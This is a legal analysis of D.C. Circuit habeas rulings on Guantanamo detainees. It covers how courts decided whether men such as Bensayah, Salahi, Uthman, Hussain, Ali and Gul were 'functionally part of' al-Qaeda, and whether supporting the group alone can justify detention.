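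The evidence for the travel plan seems to have been a single document that cited an unnamed source. Leon would not rely on it against the other five men, because he did not know enough about the source and nothing else backed it up. He relied on it against Bensayah because the government had further material about him. He concluded that Bensayah had planned to fight and to help others do the same, and that this was "direct support" for al-Qaeda. After finding support, he did not ask whether Bensayah was a member.

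On appeal the government stopped relying on some of the evidence about the "senior al-Qaida facilitator" with whom Bensayah had supposedly been in contact. It also stopped claiming any detention power beyond the AUMF and dropped the argument that Bensayah was detainable for his support, the only ground on which it had won. It argued instead that he was functionally "part of" al-Qaeda, a question Leon had never decided.

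A court of appeals normally reviews what a trial judge has found. In Bensayah, the government asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold a judgment on a ground that no judge had yet considered, and it relied on less evidence than it had used to win in the district court.

### A functional formula for an "amorphous" group

The D.C. Circuit decided *Lakhdar Boumediene v. Barack Obama*, usually cited as *Bensayah v. Obama*, on June 28, 2010, less than four weeks after *Awad*. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote for a unanimous panel with Judges Karen Henderson and Harry Edwards. He accepted the government's legal position before turning to its evidence. He wrote that the AUMF authorises detaining, "at the least", anyone who is "functionally part of" al-Qaeda.

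Ginsburg did more than Sentelle to explain why a stricter definition would not work. He cited the official report on the September 11 attacks, which describes al-Qaeda as having committees for military affairs, finance, politics and propaganda, so the group had, or once had, a formal structure. But he also cited two Congressional Research Service reports. In the first, from 2003, Audrey Kurth Cronin wrote that much about al-Qaeda's size and structure was unknown or debatable. In the second, from 2005, Kenneth Katzman reported that many saw it as "more a coalition of different groups than a unified structure". Ginsburg called the organisation "somewhat amorphous" and concluded that an exhaustive list of criteria for belonging to it was therefore impossible.

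He then set out how judges should proceed:

- They must decide each case individually.
- They must use "a functional rather than a formal approach".
- They must focus on "the actions of the individual in relation to the organization".
- Proof that a man operated within the formal command structure is "surely sufficient" but not necessary, since other signs may show that he was "sufficiently involved" to be deemed part of the group.
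- The "purely independent conduct of a freelancer" is not enough.

Ginsburg's reasoning supports part of this. If outsiders do not know how al-Qaeda is organised, a rule that requires proof of a man's place in the organisation will miss many real members. It would also reward secrecy, because the better a group hid its chain of command, the harder it would be to detain its members.

Courts could have offered a useful partial list of criteria even if an exhaustive one was impossible. They could have ranked the signs of membership that the Justice Department had listed in March 2009, or said which were weak by themselves. They could also have named something that every member must have, such as knowledge of whom he was working for. Bates had required this knowledge when he held that nobody becomes part of al-Qaeda unwittingly. Ginsburg neither mentioned nor rejected that requirement.

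The phrase "sufficiently involved" is close to circular, since it makes a man part of al-Qaeda if he is involved enough to count as part of it. The instruction to look at his actions in relation to the organisation gives the formula some content. It excludes opinions, so admiring al-Qaeda cannot make someone a member, and it excludes acts that have nothing to do with the group, however violent.

The formula is also broader than the command-structure test in a second, less noticed way. Walton had limited membership to al-Qaeda's fighting forces. Ginsburg wrote of being part of the "organization", and the passage he quoted from the September 11 report lists the finance and media committees among its "operating arms". On his wording, someone who manages al-Qaeda's accounts is a member in the same way as a fighter. Brookings makes the same observation about the 2010 rulings as a group. A detainee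 need not belong to any chain of command, let alone the military wing's.

### The freelancer

Ginsburg stated only one outer limit, the exclusion of freelancers, in half a sentence and without an example. The clearest case would be a man who admires Osama bin Laden and decides, without contacting anybody, to shoot at American soldiers. Even if he were as dangerous as any member and al-Qaeda were pleased with him, he would not be part of it, because his only relation to the organisation is that he agrees with it.

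A freelancer who is not "part of" al-Qaeda might still be detained on other grounds. The government's definition, which Ginsburg reproduced in a footnote, also covers a person who has "committed a belligerent act" in aid of enemy forces, and a lone gunman might come under that clause.

It is harder to say who else counts as a freelancer. Imagine a forger in Sarajevo who sells false passports to anyone who can pay. He is a freelancer even if a few of his customers turn out to belong to al-Qaeda. Now suppose an al-Qaeda recruiter sends him names every month and plans journeys around his deliveries, and the forger knows what the passports are for. Nobody gives him military orders, and he could stop tomorrow. But he regularly performs a function for the group, so a court taking a functional approach could well find that he is part of it.

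The two versions of the forger differ in whether he coordinates with al-Qaeda. Ginsburg's "independent" seems best read as "uncoordinated". If it meant only "not under orders", everyone who took no orders would be a freelancer, which would restore the command-structure requirement he had rejected in the same sentence. Because the limit excludes only "purely" independent conduct, it gives no clear protection to a man who mostly works alone but sometimes arranges things with al-Qaeda.

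The government had not reliably shown that Bensayah had done anything for al-Qaeda, so Ginsburg did not find, and did not need to find, that Bensayah was a freelancer.

### One document and nothing to support it

*Another Habeas Defeat for Holder's Justice Department* (Harper's, 2010) recalls that many observers had expected the ruling to depend on whether the government could lawfully detain someone as a "functional" part of al-Qaeda. It endorses the analysis of Charlie Savage of the *New York Times*, who thought the decision depended more on doubts about the government's evidence. The opinion supports his reading, since the court accepted the government's argument about the definition but still set aside the judgment in the government's favor.

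The only evidence directly suggesting that Bensayah was an al-Qaeda facilitator was the document that Leon had refused to rely on against the other five men. Much of Ginsburg's description of it is blacked out, but he quoted its warning that it was an information report and "not finally" evaluated intelligence. Leon had found some signs that the document was reliable, but he had concluded that it could not stand by itself because he could not tell who the source was or how the information had been gathered.

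Such a document can still count if other evidence corroborates it. Bensayah argued that two pieces of evidence, each unreliable alone, can never corroborate each other. Ginsburg rightly rejected this. Two doubtful informants who independently report the same unusual detail are more credible together than either is alone. But the supporting evidence has to make the particular accusation more likely, in this case that Bensayah arranged travel for al-Qaeda. The government offered three kinds of support.

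The first was his alleged link to the senior al-Qaeda figure. Ginsburg was willing to assume that this person worked for al-Qaeda, even though the government had dropped much of its evidence for that. It made no difference, because there was no direct evidence that Bensayah had ever communicated with any al-Qaeda member, let alone to arrange travel. The document named some people whose travel he had allegedly planned, but Leon himself had found that the evidence did not support those allegations.

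The government also pointed to Bensayah's travel on false passports, some of them in an assumed name. He admitted using them and explained that he had feared persecution if he was sent back to Algeria. He also submitted statements that possessing false papers is no proof of terrorism or of helping others to travel, which the government did not rebut. "We agree," Ginsburg wrote. An al-Qaeda travel agent would probably know how to use a false passport, but so would many refugees, so Bensayah's use of them did not favour either explanation.

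Finally, there were "serious questions" about where Bensayah had been in the early 1990s. Ginsburg thought these could at most damage Bensayah's credibility. No version of his whereabouts connected him with al-Qaeda, and the government's claim concerned what he was doing in 2001, most of a decade later.

Leon indicated in a later order that he would have trusted the document even without the link to the senior figure. The panel disagreed, holding that the three kinds of evidence, alone or together, did not corroborate the document enough. It barred him from relying on the document again unless the government produced new evidence.

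Georgetown Law's *Bensayah v. Obama (D.C. Cir. June 28, 2010)* (2010) suggests that the government's switch from arguing that Bensayah supported al-Qaeda to arguing that he was part of it may not have affected the result. It probably did not, because both claims rested on the same document, which was too unreliable to prove either.

### A win without release

The D.C. Circuit reversed Leon's judgment but did not order Bensayah's release. It sent the case back so that both sides could present evidence on whether he was functionally part of al-Qaeda. This was defensible because the legal theory had changed and Leon had never ruled on the new one. But it also gave the government a chance to find more evidence after its existing evidence had fallen short, when Bensayah had already been in custody for more than eight years.

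The new hearing never produced a ruling, so no court ever decided whether Bensayah was part of al-Qaeda. On December 5, 2013, the Defense Department announced that it had sent him to Algeria after several government agencies reviewed his case (Wakeman, 2013, *Two More Guantanamo Detainees Transferred to Algeria*). He had used false passports to avoid Algeria, and he had remained at Guantanamo for almost three and a half years after winning his appeal. A month after the transfer was announced, the D.C. Circuit vacated the 2008 judgment against him at his request, and in February 2014 Leon dismissed the case as moot.

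The reversal was only partly due to the reason Leon gave in his final order, that the government had stopped relying on the evidence he had used in 2008. Ginsburg had explained that the remaining evidence would be insufficient even if the government was right about the disputed al-Qaeda contact.

### What the formula settles and what depends on proof

Awad and Bensayah were issued within a month of each other and take the same approach to membership, so their different outcomes must come mainly from the facts.

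| | Awad | Bensayah |
|---|---|---|
| Place of capture | A hospital floor held by al-Qaeda fighters | Bosnia |
| Alleged role | Fighter | Arranger of travel |
| What he admitted | He had come to Afghanistan to fight | He had used false passports |
| Proven contact with al-Qaeda members | Yes, behind the barricade | None |
| Source of the main accusation | A named man who had been in the room | An unnamed source |
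| Supporting evidence | Overlapping lists of names and press reports | Nothing that pointed to work for al-Qaeda |
| Result | Detention upheld | New hearing ordered |

The change of test mattered more to Awad than to Bensayah. If the D.C. Circuit had required proof that a detainee took orders, Awad would have had a good chance of winning, or at least of having his case sent back for a finding. Bensayah would have been in the same position under either test, because the government had not proved the conduct it alleged.

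*Bensayah* is therefore also a weaker precedent for detainees than it looks. The panel did not hold that a man who arranges travel for al-Qaeda is outside the group. If the government had proved its allegations, such a man would seem to fit the formula well, since he does a job the organisation needs in coordination with its members. The case shows that a court will require some reliable connection with al-Qaeda before it infers membership, but not how strong that connection must be.

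The formula also leaves individual judges to decide how long someone has to be involved, how much he has to do, and how far his intentions count. Ginsburg told judges to focus on actions, yet the most important evidence that Awad was a fighter and not just a patient was his admitted reason for coming to Afghanistan. A patient with the same injury who had come to Kandahar on business would have had a much better case. This reliance on purpose can be reconciled with Ginsburg's instruction, because a man's purpose helps a court understand what he was doing.

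The D.C. Circuit reviews how trial judges fill these gaps. Ginsburg explained that whether the government has proved particular conduct is a question of fact, on which the court defers to the trial judge unless he has clearly erred. Whether that conduct makes a man "part of" al-Qaeda is a question of law, which the court decides for itself. Because there is no list of criteria to apply, a trial judge can find every fact correctly and still be reversed for misjudging whether those facts make the man "part of" al-Qaeda.

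The rulings soon affected other detainees' cases. In November 2010 the D.C. Circuit (2010) reviewed a ruling in favour of Mohamedou Ould Salahi. The trial judge had found that Salahi was an al-Qaeda sympathiser who gave its members "sporadic support" but was not part of the group when he was captured. The appeals court said that *Awad*, *Bensayah* and a third decision from that summer cast "serious doubt" on the judge's approach. A few months later, in *Hatim v. Gates*, the D.C. Circuit (2011) rejected the stricter version of the test that Urbina had applied to Saeed Hatim, holding that he had been wrong to require proof of a place in the command structure. Elsea and Garcia record that the Supreme Court declined Awad's request to review his own case.

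## Which facts have later courts accepted as proof of membership?

Mohamedou Ould Salahi swore an oath of loyalty to al-Qaeda in March 1991, more than ten years before his capture. No court found that Al-Bihani, Awad or Bensayah had sworn one. A trial judge ordered Salahi's release in 2010, and on appeal the D.C. Circuit had to apply the functional formula to a man who had certainly belonged to al-Qaeda once but might since have left. In *Salahi v. Obama* (2010), it vacated the release order and sent the case back.

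### An old oath and occasional favours

Salahi, a Mauritanian who was attending college in Germany, went to Afghanistan in December 1990 to support the mujahideen, Islamic rebels fighting the country's Communist government. He trained at an al-Qaeda camp and swore the oath soon afterwards. He went back to Germany in March 1992, after hearing that the rebels had started fighting each other. He said he cut all ties with al-Qaeda at that point.

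The trial judge found that Salahi had stayed in touch with several al-Qaeda members. In 1997 he faxed an al-Qaeda operative asking for help finding a "true Group and Place" for men who wanted to fight. At the request of his cousin, a senior al-Qaeda figure, he met the group's alleged telecommunications chief, whom he drove around during a visit to Germany. One night in October 1999 he put up three men, including Ramzi bin al-Shibh, who later helped coordinate the September 11 attacks. The government claimed that Salahi had persuaded all three to go to Afghanistan, and that the other two became pilots in the attacks. The judge found only that the three men had stayed the night and that somebody had talked about jihad and Afghanistan.

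Much of the government's case came from Salahi's statements to interrogators, who the government conceded had mistreated him in the summer of 2003. The judge therefore gave little weight to statements that other evidence did not support. The remaining evidence showed contacts and favours but no orders, and the judge thought this decided the case under the command-structure test.

Judge David Tatel, writing for the D.C. Circuit in Salahi's case, held that after *Awad* and *Bensayah* a lack of orders could not settle whether a man was part of al-Qaeda. Awad had joined men in the middle of a siege, so it hardly mattered whether anyone had told him what to do. But the government accused Salahi only of services such as recruiting, hosting and moving money, which he could have performed either for al-Qaeda or as a freelancer. Tatel wrote that in such a case it "may well be relevant" whether al-Qaeda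 had ordered them. This is a sensible refinement of *Bensayah*, because a court needs to know more about a man's arrangements with the group the further he is from the fighting.

The government wanted the appeals court to rule against Salahi at once. Tatel refused because the trial judge, who had been looking for orders, had left several other factual questions open:

- Did Salahi have a tacit understanding with al-Qaeda operatives that he would send them would-be fighters?
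- What did he say to bin al-Shibh?
- Did al-Qaeda operatives ask him to help with telecommunications projects in Sudan, Afghanistan or Pakistan?
- Did he help al-Qaeda to plan attacks meant to overload computer systems, even if the attacks never took place?
- Did his many ties to known operatives suggest that he was still a trusted member?

The questions about a tacit understanding and about requests for help support reading "independent" in *Bensayah* as "uncoordinated". The last question is a looser test of membership, since people may trust a cousin or an old comrade who has left the group.

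Tatel also thought the trial judge had looked at some of the evidence too much in isolation. The judge had written that the government feared Salahi might "renew his oath". Tatel replied that if Salahi was still helping al-Qaeda, he might never have stopped keeping his oath, and so might have had no need to renew it.

### From a win to a loss without a new hearing

Uthman Abdul Rahim Mohammed Uthman, a Yemeni, also won in the trial court in 2010. The government had alleged that he trained at an al-Qaeda camp, fought the Northern Alliance and became one of Osama bin Laden's bodyguards. The judge found that the government had proved none of this, and it did not challenge those findings on appeal. The judge was also not persuaded that Uthman had taken and carried out orders.

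In March 2011, in *Uthman v. Obama* (2011), the D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling and told the trial court to deny the petition. Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous panel, relied on seven circumstances that the judge had found or that nobody contested:

1. Uthman's capture took place on December 15, 2001, near Tora Bora, the Afghan cave complex where al-Qaeda had gathered for a major battle.
2. He was travelling with two of bin Laden's bodyguards and a Taliban fighter.
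3. He knew all three from a religious school in Yemen where al-Qaeda had recruited fighters.
4. He had reached Afghanistan by a route that al-Qaeda recruits used, passing through a Taliban office in Pakistan.
5. He lied about who had paid for the journey.
6. A witness had seen him at an al-Qaeda guesthouse.
7. His own account of his travels depended on a series of unlikely coincidences.

None of these facts shows Uthman taking an order, so Kavanaugh had to repeat that a place in the command structure is sufficient for membership but not necessary. If it had been necessary, Uthman's win in the trial court would have stood. Because it was not, only a legal question remained, and the appeals court could decide that itself. Salahi's case had gone back to the trial court because important findings were missing, but the panel in Uthman's case thought it already had enough findings to decide.

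Together the facts are persuasive, especially those about Uthman's three companions. A traveller escaping a war is much less likely to meet three old schoolmates by chance near al-Qaeda's last stronghold, two of them guarding its leader, than to join a group of strangers. Uthman said he had gone to Afghanistan to teach the Koran, but he could not name a student or describe the school.

Other parts of the list are weaker than they look. The seventh item adds a few details but mostly repeats the place of capture and the companions. Kavanaugh described a "small group", although according to a footnote, Uthman told interrogators he was with about 20 to 30 other men. The list also includes Uthman's lie about money. He said he had saved up by selling food at a roadside shack in the summers, but a sheikh had paid. The trial judge made no finding on whether the sheikh supported terrorism, so although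 the lie shows that Uthman was hiding something, it doesn't show what he was hiding.

Kavanaugh conceded that being caught in this company "might not be precisely the same" as being caught in German uniform near the Normandy beaches in June 1944. The difference is larger than he allowed, because an army gives its uniform to people it has enlisted, and a person can walk beside a bodyguard without having joined al-Qaeda.

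The opinion also never identifies anything that Uthman did for al-Qaeda, although Ginsburg's functional approach in *Bensayah* suggests that judges should look for a function the detainee performed. The court instead treated Uthman's actions as evidence that he had joined. That may be reasonable for a man leaving a battlefield with fighters, since he was probably a recruit of some kind, but it means that a court can find someone "functionally" part of al-Qaeda without knowing what he did for it.

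The evidence was more direct in Musa'ab al-Madhwani's case, decided two months later. Two men in a coffee shop talked to al-Madhwani, an unemployed Yemeni who had recently finished high school, about Afghanistan, and one of them gave him a plane ticket. At a guesthouse in Kandahar, his hosts took his passport and told him he would get it back after two months of military training. He spent nearly a month learning to use rifles at a mountain camp, which the trial judge concluded was al-Farouq, an al-Qaeda camp where several of the September 11 hijackers had trained. When the camp closed after the attacks, he left carrying a rifle, along with about twenty other recruits and two of the trainers.

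In *Al-Madhwani v. Obama* (2011), the D.C. Circuit upheld al-Madhwani's detention almost entirely on his own testimony, even though the trial judge had discounted 23 interrogation reports because of the mistreatment he said he had suffered. Pakistani forces had captured him in Karachi on September 11, 2002, in a raid during which two of his associates fought to the death. The trial judge found that one of them belonged to al-Qaeda.

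Al-Madhwani had lost in the trial court under the command-structure test. The judge inferred from his training and his later life among members that he functioned within the structure, whereas Uthman's judge had wanted to be convinced that Uthman received and executed orders. A recruit could therefore lose even under the command-structure test, at least once the government had proved that he trained at a camp.

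Al-Madhwani's claim of reluctance is the difficult part of his story. He said he agreed to the training only to recover his passport, and that he was afraid of getting into trouble if he got rid of the rifle. Henderson, writing for the panel, counted the rifle against him because he carried it at the request of his superiors, and she did not discuss whether fear makes a difference. Fear may not matter, since a conscript in a regular army can be detained however unwilling he is. The comparison is imperfect, though, because judges infer membership of al-Qaeda from a man's choices, and a conscript's legal status does not depend on his.

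Al-Madhwani also damaged his own credibility with testimony that neither court believed. He said that on his way to Pakistan, a stranger drove up and asked whether anybody had lost their belongings, and that his passport turned out to be in the car.

### Housemates, a rifle and a false name

By 2013 the D.C. Circuit had decided so many of these cases that its opinions consisted largely of comparisons with earlier cases. In *Hussain v. Obama* (2013), Judge Thomas Griffith called Abdul al Qader Ahmed Hussain's case "a fastball down the middle". Judge Harry Edwards, who had joined the *Bensayah* opinion three years earlier, thought Hussain should have won and voted against him only because precedent required it.

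Hussain left Yemen as a teenager in 1999 and moved between Pakistan and Afghanistan. In Pakistan he stayed at mosques run by Jama'at al-Tablighi, a missionary organisation that the court described as closely aligned with al-Qaeda. From November 2000 he spent ten months north of Kabul, near the front between the Taliban and the Northern Alliance. He lived there with three Taliban guards, who gave him an AK-47 and taught him to use it. He said the rifle was for protection against thieves and wild animals.

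Griffith applied what he called the "duck test", under which something that looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck. Edwards found this "quite invidious" because almost any young Muslim man travelling in the region might meet it. Griffith reasonably answered that most travellers do not spend ten months living with armed Taliban guards who train them to use a rifle.

The two judges also disagreed about the rifle. Griffith's opinion refers to Hussain carrying it, but Edwards objected that the trial court had never found that he carried it around or used it. Griffith replied in a footnote that carrying it was not the critical point, because the Taliban had armed Hussain while he lived among them near the front, and that "alone demonstrates loyalty to a shared cause". Being given the rifle is good evidence that the guards trusted him. But Al-Bihani had cooked for his unit and obeyed its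 commander as well as holding its rifle, and nobody showed that Hussain had any job.

Edwards weakened his argument by asking whether Hussain had planned, committed or aided the September 11 attacks. That reading of the AUMF leaves out its reference to organisations, and few ordinary recruits would be detainable under it.

Edwards's criticism of how the court weighed the evidence is better. He thought that judges in these cases claimed to apply the preponderance standard but accepted much less: evidence that a reasonable person could find adequate. He also accused the majority of shifting the burden of proof. Griffith had treated Hussain's inconsistent explanations of his last months in Pakistan as evidence that Hussain was still affiliated with the enemy. Courts may draw such an inference from a lie, and often do. Edwards argued that a man recounting his teenage years may sound unbelievable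 for other reasons, and that the government must still prove its own case.

Six months later, Kavanaugh and Edwards disagreed about Abdul Razak Ali, an Algerian. In March 2002 American and Pakistani forces captured him in a four-bedroom house in Faisalabad, Pakistan, with Abu Zubaydah, who had run training camps in Afghanistan. Ali said that he had mistaken it for a public guesthouse, and complained of "guilt by guesthouse". In *Ali v. Obama* (2013), the D.C. Circuit repeated its earlier statements that a stay at such a house is "overwhelming" evidence of membership. But Kavanaugh expressly declined to decide whether it would be enough alone, because he counted six further facts:

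- The other residents included Abu Zubaydah and his senior lieutenants.
- Ali had been there for about 18 days.
- The house contained pro-al-Qaeda literature, electrical components and a device of a kind typically used to make remote-controlled bombs.
- He took English lessons there, which the leaders offered to prepare men for attacks in English-speaking places.
- He had gone to Afghanistan after September 11 to fight American and allied forces.
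- He gave interrogators a false name and nationality for more than two years.

The first and third of these facts are more about the house than about Ali. Still, bomb-makers in hiding are unlikely to let a stranger live with them for 18 days, and Ali and the others could identify one another. The evidence that he intended to fight was less certain. It came from an FBI agent's notes of an interview with a man called "Abdul Razzaq", the false name Ali was using, and the notes gave the wrong guesthouse as the place of capture. Kavanaugh mocked the objection based on this error as "innocence-by-typo". He was probably right to reject it, because the birthplace, date of birth and relatives' names in the notes all matched Ali's.

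Bensayah, another Algerian, could explain his false passports by saying he feared being sent home. Ali could hardly give the same explanation, because he claimed to have nothing else in his past to hide.

Edwards wrote that Ali's "principal sin" was living in a guesthouse for about 18 days. That understates the evidence, but he was objecting more to the legal rule than to the finding. He thought the circuit's cases had created a "personal associations" test that went well beyond the AUMF and the 2011 detention statute, and he asked whether they had made habeas proceedings like Ali's "functionally useless". Kavanaugh gave the familiar answer that al-Qaeda publishes no roster. That explains why associations are relevant, but not how much they should count when the government cannot show what the man did.

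*Ali* also depended on treating Abu Zubaydah's followers as an "associated force". Ali had not disputed this and an earlier decision had settled it, so a Just Security commentary was a little harsh in criticising Kavanaugh for assuming it almost without argument. But Abu Zubaydah's own position is odd, because in *Muhammad Husayn v. Gates* (2022), more than eight years after the ruling against Ali, the trial court still described the basis for holding him as the government's allegation that he was part of al-Qaeda and associated forces and substantially supported them.

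The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Hussain's case in April 2014 and, in *Ali v. Obama* (2014), turned down Ali's that October.

### How a member, or a whole group, can leave

In Salahi's case, the government accepted that a detainee must have been part of al-Qaeda when he was captured, so a member who had really quit before then could not be detained as a member. It is harder to prove whether someone quit. The government argued that anyone who has sworn loyalty to al-Qaeda should have to show that he later left, and it cited the passage in *Hamdi* that allows the burden of proof to shift to the prisoner.

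Judge Tatel decided for himself, rather than leaving it to the trial judge, whether to presume that Salahi remained a member of al-Qaeda because he had sworn its oath. He thought such a presumption might be fair for a man who swore the oath on September 12, 2001 and was caught soon afterwards. But Salahi swore it in March 1991, when al-Qaeda and the United States both wanted to bring down the Communist government in Afghanistan. Bin Laden issued his first religious ruling against American forces in 1992, the year Salahi said he left. The D.C. Circuit therefore kept the burden of proof on the government but allowed the oath to count as evidence.

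The gap was much shorter for Hussain, who had left his Taliban housemates by September 11, 2001, and was captured about six months later. Griffith looked for "concrete, affirmative steps to dissociate" from the enemy and found none. He also cited an earlier case, *Al-Adahi v. Obama*, in which the court saw no evidence that the detainee had disassociated himself from al-Qaeda, even though it had expelled him.

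The two rulings can stand together if membership is presumed to continue for some months but not for ten years. Neither ruling specifies when the presumption ends. In Hussain's case, it also seems to shift part of the burden of proof to the prisoner without the court acknowledging it, because he loses if the record contains no evidence that he left. Griffith did not list the steps that would have helped, but he noted that Hussain had made no effort to go home to Yemen or enrol in a school, so either might have counted. Leaving the front and crossing a border did not count. A clandestine group does not issue papers showing that someone has joined or left, and a man who announces that he is leaving may put himself in danger.

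Asadullah Haroon Gul grew up in a refugee camp in Pakistan run by Hezb-e-Islami Gulbuddin (HIG), an Afghan armed group that fought alongside al-Qaeda after the American invasion. HIG issued him a membership identification card when he was ten. He later commanded its operations in an Afghan province, where his men attacked coalition forces. Afghan forces captured him in 2007. HIG made peace with the Afghan government in 2016, and in 2018 the Justice Department stopped relying on his HIG membership to justify holding him. It argued instead that he was functionally part of al-Qaeda.

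In *Gul v. Biden* (2021), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the leader of Hezb-e-Islami Gulbuddin (HIG) had sent Gul and about eleven others to Tora Bora in late 2001, after bin Laden asked for help. Gul helped hide bin Laden during 2002. He carried letters and money for al-Qaeda operatives for about a year, and ran errands for al-Qaeda's chief of military operations. This is much more than the government proved against Uthman. Mehta nonetheless ordered Gul's release, because he had "acted solely as a member of HIG".

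*Gul v. Biden* (Bradatan 2022), a commentary on the decision, sets out the reasoning. The government argued that HIG members whose actions served al-Qaeda's purposes were part of al-Qaeda. Mehta replied that the detention statute lists al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces separately. A force becomes "associated" by helping al-Qaeda, so if the same help also made its members part of al-Qaeda, the third category would be unnecessary. He also relied on the law-of-war principle that allies keep their separate identities. Once HIG had made peace, Gul did not have to take his own steps to dissociate from al-Qaeda.

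As a fallback, the government argued that Gul had gone beyond what HIG wanted, citing interrogation reports in which he called some of his dealings "unofficial". Mehta found that Gul's HIG commander had directed him to help the al-Qaeda operatives, and that the government had not shown any contacts with al-Qaeda beyond those that came with his role in HIG. The D.C. Circuit had not required courts to determine who gave a detainee his orders, but doing so helped Mehta decide which organisation Gul belonged to.

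Mehta's reading of the functional test is sound, though it may seem strange to free a man who did so much for al-Qaeda because he formally belonged to another group. Under *Bensayah*, judges are to consider a man's actions "in relation to the organization", and Gul dealt with al-Qaeda as an officer in an allied force. Mehta's decision does not bind other judges, and it helps only detainees whose group has leaders who can make peace on its behalf, which excludes individual members of al-Qaeda.

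Gul's lawyers said his was the first such victory in ten years, according to the Press Herald. He remained at Guantanamo until June 2022, when the government sent him to Qatar and Qatari officials handed him over to Taliban representatives. When it announced the transfer, the Defense Department cited Mehta's ruling and a review board's decision, eleven days before the ruling, that Gul could leave.

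On the day he granted the petition, Mehta also rejected Gul's argument that the American withdrawal from Afghanistan required his immediate release. Several later rulings concern that argument rather than membership. In *Rahim v. Biden*, for example, the trial court refused to free an alleged translator for bin Laden because the United States was still fighting al-Qaeda elsewhere. The court had not yet decided whether Muhammed Rahim was part of al-Qaeda, because the government had until April 2024 to finish handing over evidence in the habeas case he filed in July 2009. In *Al-Hela v. Biden* (2023), the full D.C. Circuit considered the case of a man whom the trial judge had found detainable for supporting al-Qaeda.

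### Which facts recur

The table also includes *Hatim v. Gates*, in which the D.C. Circuit vacated a ruling in a detainee's favor and saw "no useful purpose in reciting the evidence".

| Case | Place of capture | Main facts | Trial result | Appeal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salahi (2010) | Mauritania | Oath in 1991, contacts with al-Qaeda members, occasional help | Detainee won | Vacated and sent back for new findings |
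| Hatim (2011) | Not stated by the appeals court | None recited on appeal | Detainee won | Vacated and sent back |
| Uthman (2011) | Near Tora Bora, on the Afghan-Pakistani border | Bin Laden's bodyguards as companions, guesthouse sighting, lie about funding | Detainee won | Reversed, petition denied |
| Al-Madhwani (2011) | Karachi, Pakistan | Guesthouse, camp training, rifle, al-Qaeda companion, implausible passport story | Government won | Upheld |
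| Hussain (2013) | Faisalabad, Pakistan | Ten months with Taliban guards near the front, rifle, mosque stays, inconsistent explanations | Government won | Upheld |
| Ali (2013) | Faisalabad, Pakistan | Shared a house with Abu Zubaydah, English lessons, intent to fight, false name | Government won | Upheld |
| Gul (2021) | Nangarhar, Afghanistan | HIG commander, courier for al-Qaeda, contacts with its leaders | Detainee won | Released in 2022 |

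In every case where a court described the evidence, the detainee had been in the company of known members or fighters. The D.C. Circuit ruled outright against four men, all of whom had also given accounts that judges disbelieved. The court repeated in several opinions that a false excuse is often strong evidence of guilt. It did not find that any of the four had ever fired at anyone.

The court has said that some facts, such as attending a school where al-Qaeda recruited or staying at a Jama'at al-Tablighi mosque, would carry little weight alone or would not be enough. Moving around Afghanistan during the fighting is not conclusive, and Salahi's old oath was too weak even to shift the burden of proof. The court has called a stay at a guesthouse or training camp "overwhelming" evidence. But each of the men in the table who lost had other facts against him, and *Ali* left open whether a guesthouse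 stay alone would be enough.

None of these detainees has won on the ground that he was a freelancer. Gul won because he was working for another organisation, and Bensayah had obtained a new hearing because the government could not reliably connect him with al-Qaeda at all. Without that connection, the government loses before a judge has to consider whether the man acted independently. If he was living or travelling with members, judges treat that as evidence that he had joined them. The limit on detaining freelancers would matter most for someone with proven contacts who occasionally helped al-Qaeda on his own initiative. Salahi came closest to that description, but the D.C. Circuit vacated his win before any court had decided whether he met it.

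## Can someone be held for support alone?

The government had alleged that Salahi aided the September 11 attacks and that he purposefully and materially supported forces associated with al-Qaeda. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled in November 2010, its lawyers had dropped both claims and argued only that he was a member of al-Qaeda. If the government had kept the support claim, and if support is a valid ground for detention, it might not have mattered whether Salahi had left al-Qaeda or had helped it only as a freelancer.

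The freelancer limit in *Bensayah* restricts only who counts as "part of" al-Qaeda. A rich man who sent the group a million dollars without ever contacting anyone in it would be acting independently, so he would not be part of it, but his support would plainly be substantial. If support alone is enough, the government could detain him anyway, and the limit would affect only the legal ground for his detention.

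### Why Judge Bates rejected support

In *Hamlily*, decided in May 2009, Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that support was not a separate ground for detention. At a hearing the month before, he had asked the government where the laws of war allowed an army to detain people merely for supporting the enemy.

Government lawyers cited co-belligerency, the law on allies in war, to justify detaining people for support alone. Judge Bates answered that this principle applies to states and armed groups, and he saw no plausible way to extend it to individuals. He pressed the lawyers repeatedly and concluded that they had no better justification. They could explain only that they wanted to detain people "who are not technically part of al-Qaeda" but have a meaningful connection to it, such as financiers.

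Bates thought the government had borrowed the idea of detaining people for support alone from criminal law, where supporting terrorists is an offence. He accepted that it might be good policy and that Congress might legislate on it, but he found no basis for it in the AUMF or the laws of war. For the same reason, he refused to let the government detain someone only for having "directly supported hostilities". The government could still detain anyone who had committed a belligerent act, which Bates took to mean direct participation in the fighting.

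His ruling still allowed the government to use support as evidence of membership, which limited how much it helped detainees. He expected his approach to differ little from Walton's in practice. A man who moved money for al-Qaeda every month could lose under either approach, since regular help suggests that he belongs. The ruling would matter more for the rich donor, because one large gift is strong evidence of support but weak evidence of membership.

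### The other view in *Al-Bihani*

Eight months later, in *Al-Bihani*, the D.C. Circuit called membership and support "independently sufficient" for detention. The panel found that Al-Bihani, a cook, was both a member and a supporter, so the case was a poor test of whether support alone is enough. But Judge Brown's opinion also found him detainable on the assumption that he was only a contractor. Courts treat alternative grounds for a decision as holdings, so her view of support is hard to dismiss as dictum.

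Judge Brown's reasoning in Al-Bihani is less secure, since it depended on statutes about who may face a military trial. The case also concerned an armed man near the front, whose situation was very different from that of someone who helps al-Qaeda from another country.

### The government's lawyers disagree

The Obama administration's lawyers disagreed about that kind of supporter. Charlie Savage of the *New York Times* revealed the dispute in March 2010. According to The Daily Beast's summary of his reporting, *Obama Lawyers Split on Detentions*, some of the lawyers had argued the previous summer that an Algerian (Bensayah) who helped al-Qaeda recruits travel to Afghanistan was not as detainable as an al-Qaeda fighter.

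Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote a secret memo on the question. He argued that the laws of war did not support Bensayah's detention, while Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's top lawyer, wanted to interpret those laws more flexibly, according to the Harvard National Security Journal's *Guantanamo Case Highlights Obama Administration's Divide Over National Security Strategy* (2010). The American Prospect described the issue as whether a man captured in Bosnia, outside the combat zone, met the threshold of "substantial support". UPI (2010) reported that career officials at the Justice Department and political appointees in national security posts were also involved in the wider conflict over counter-terrorism powers.

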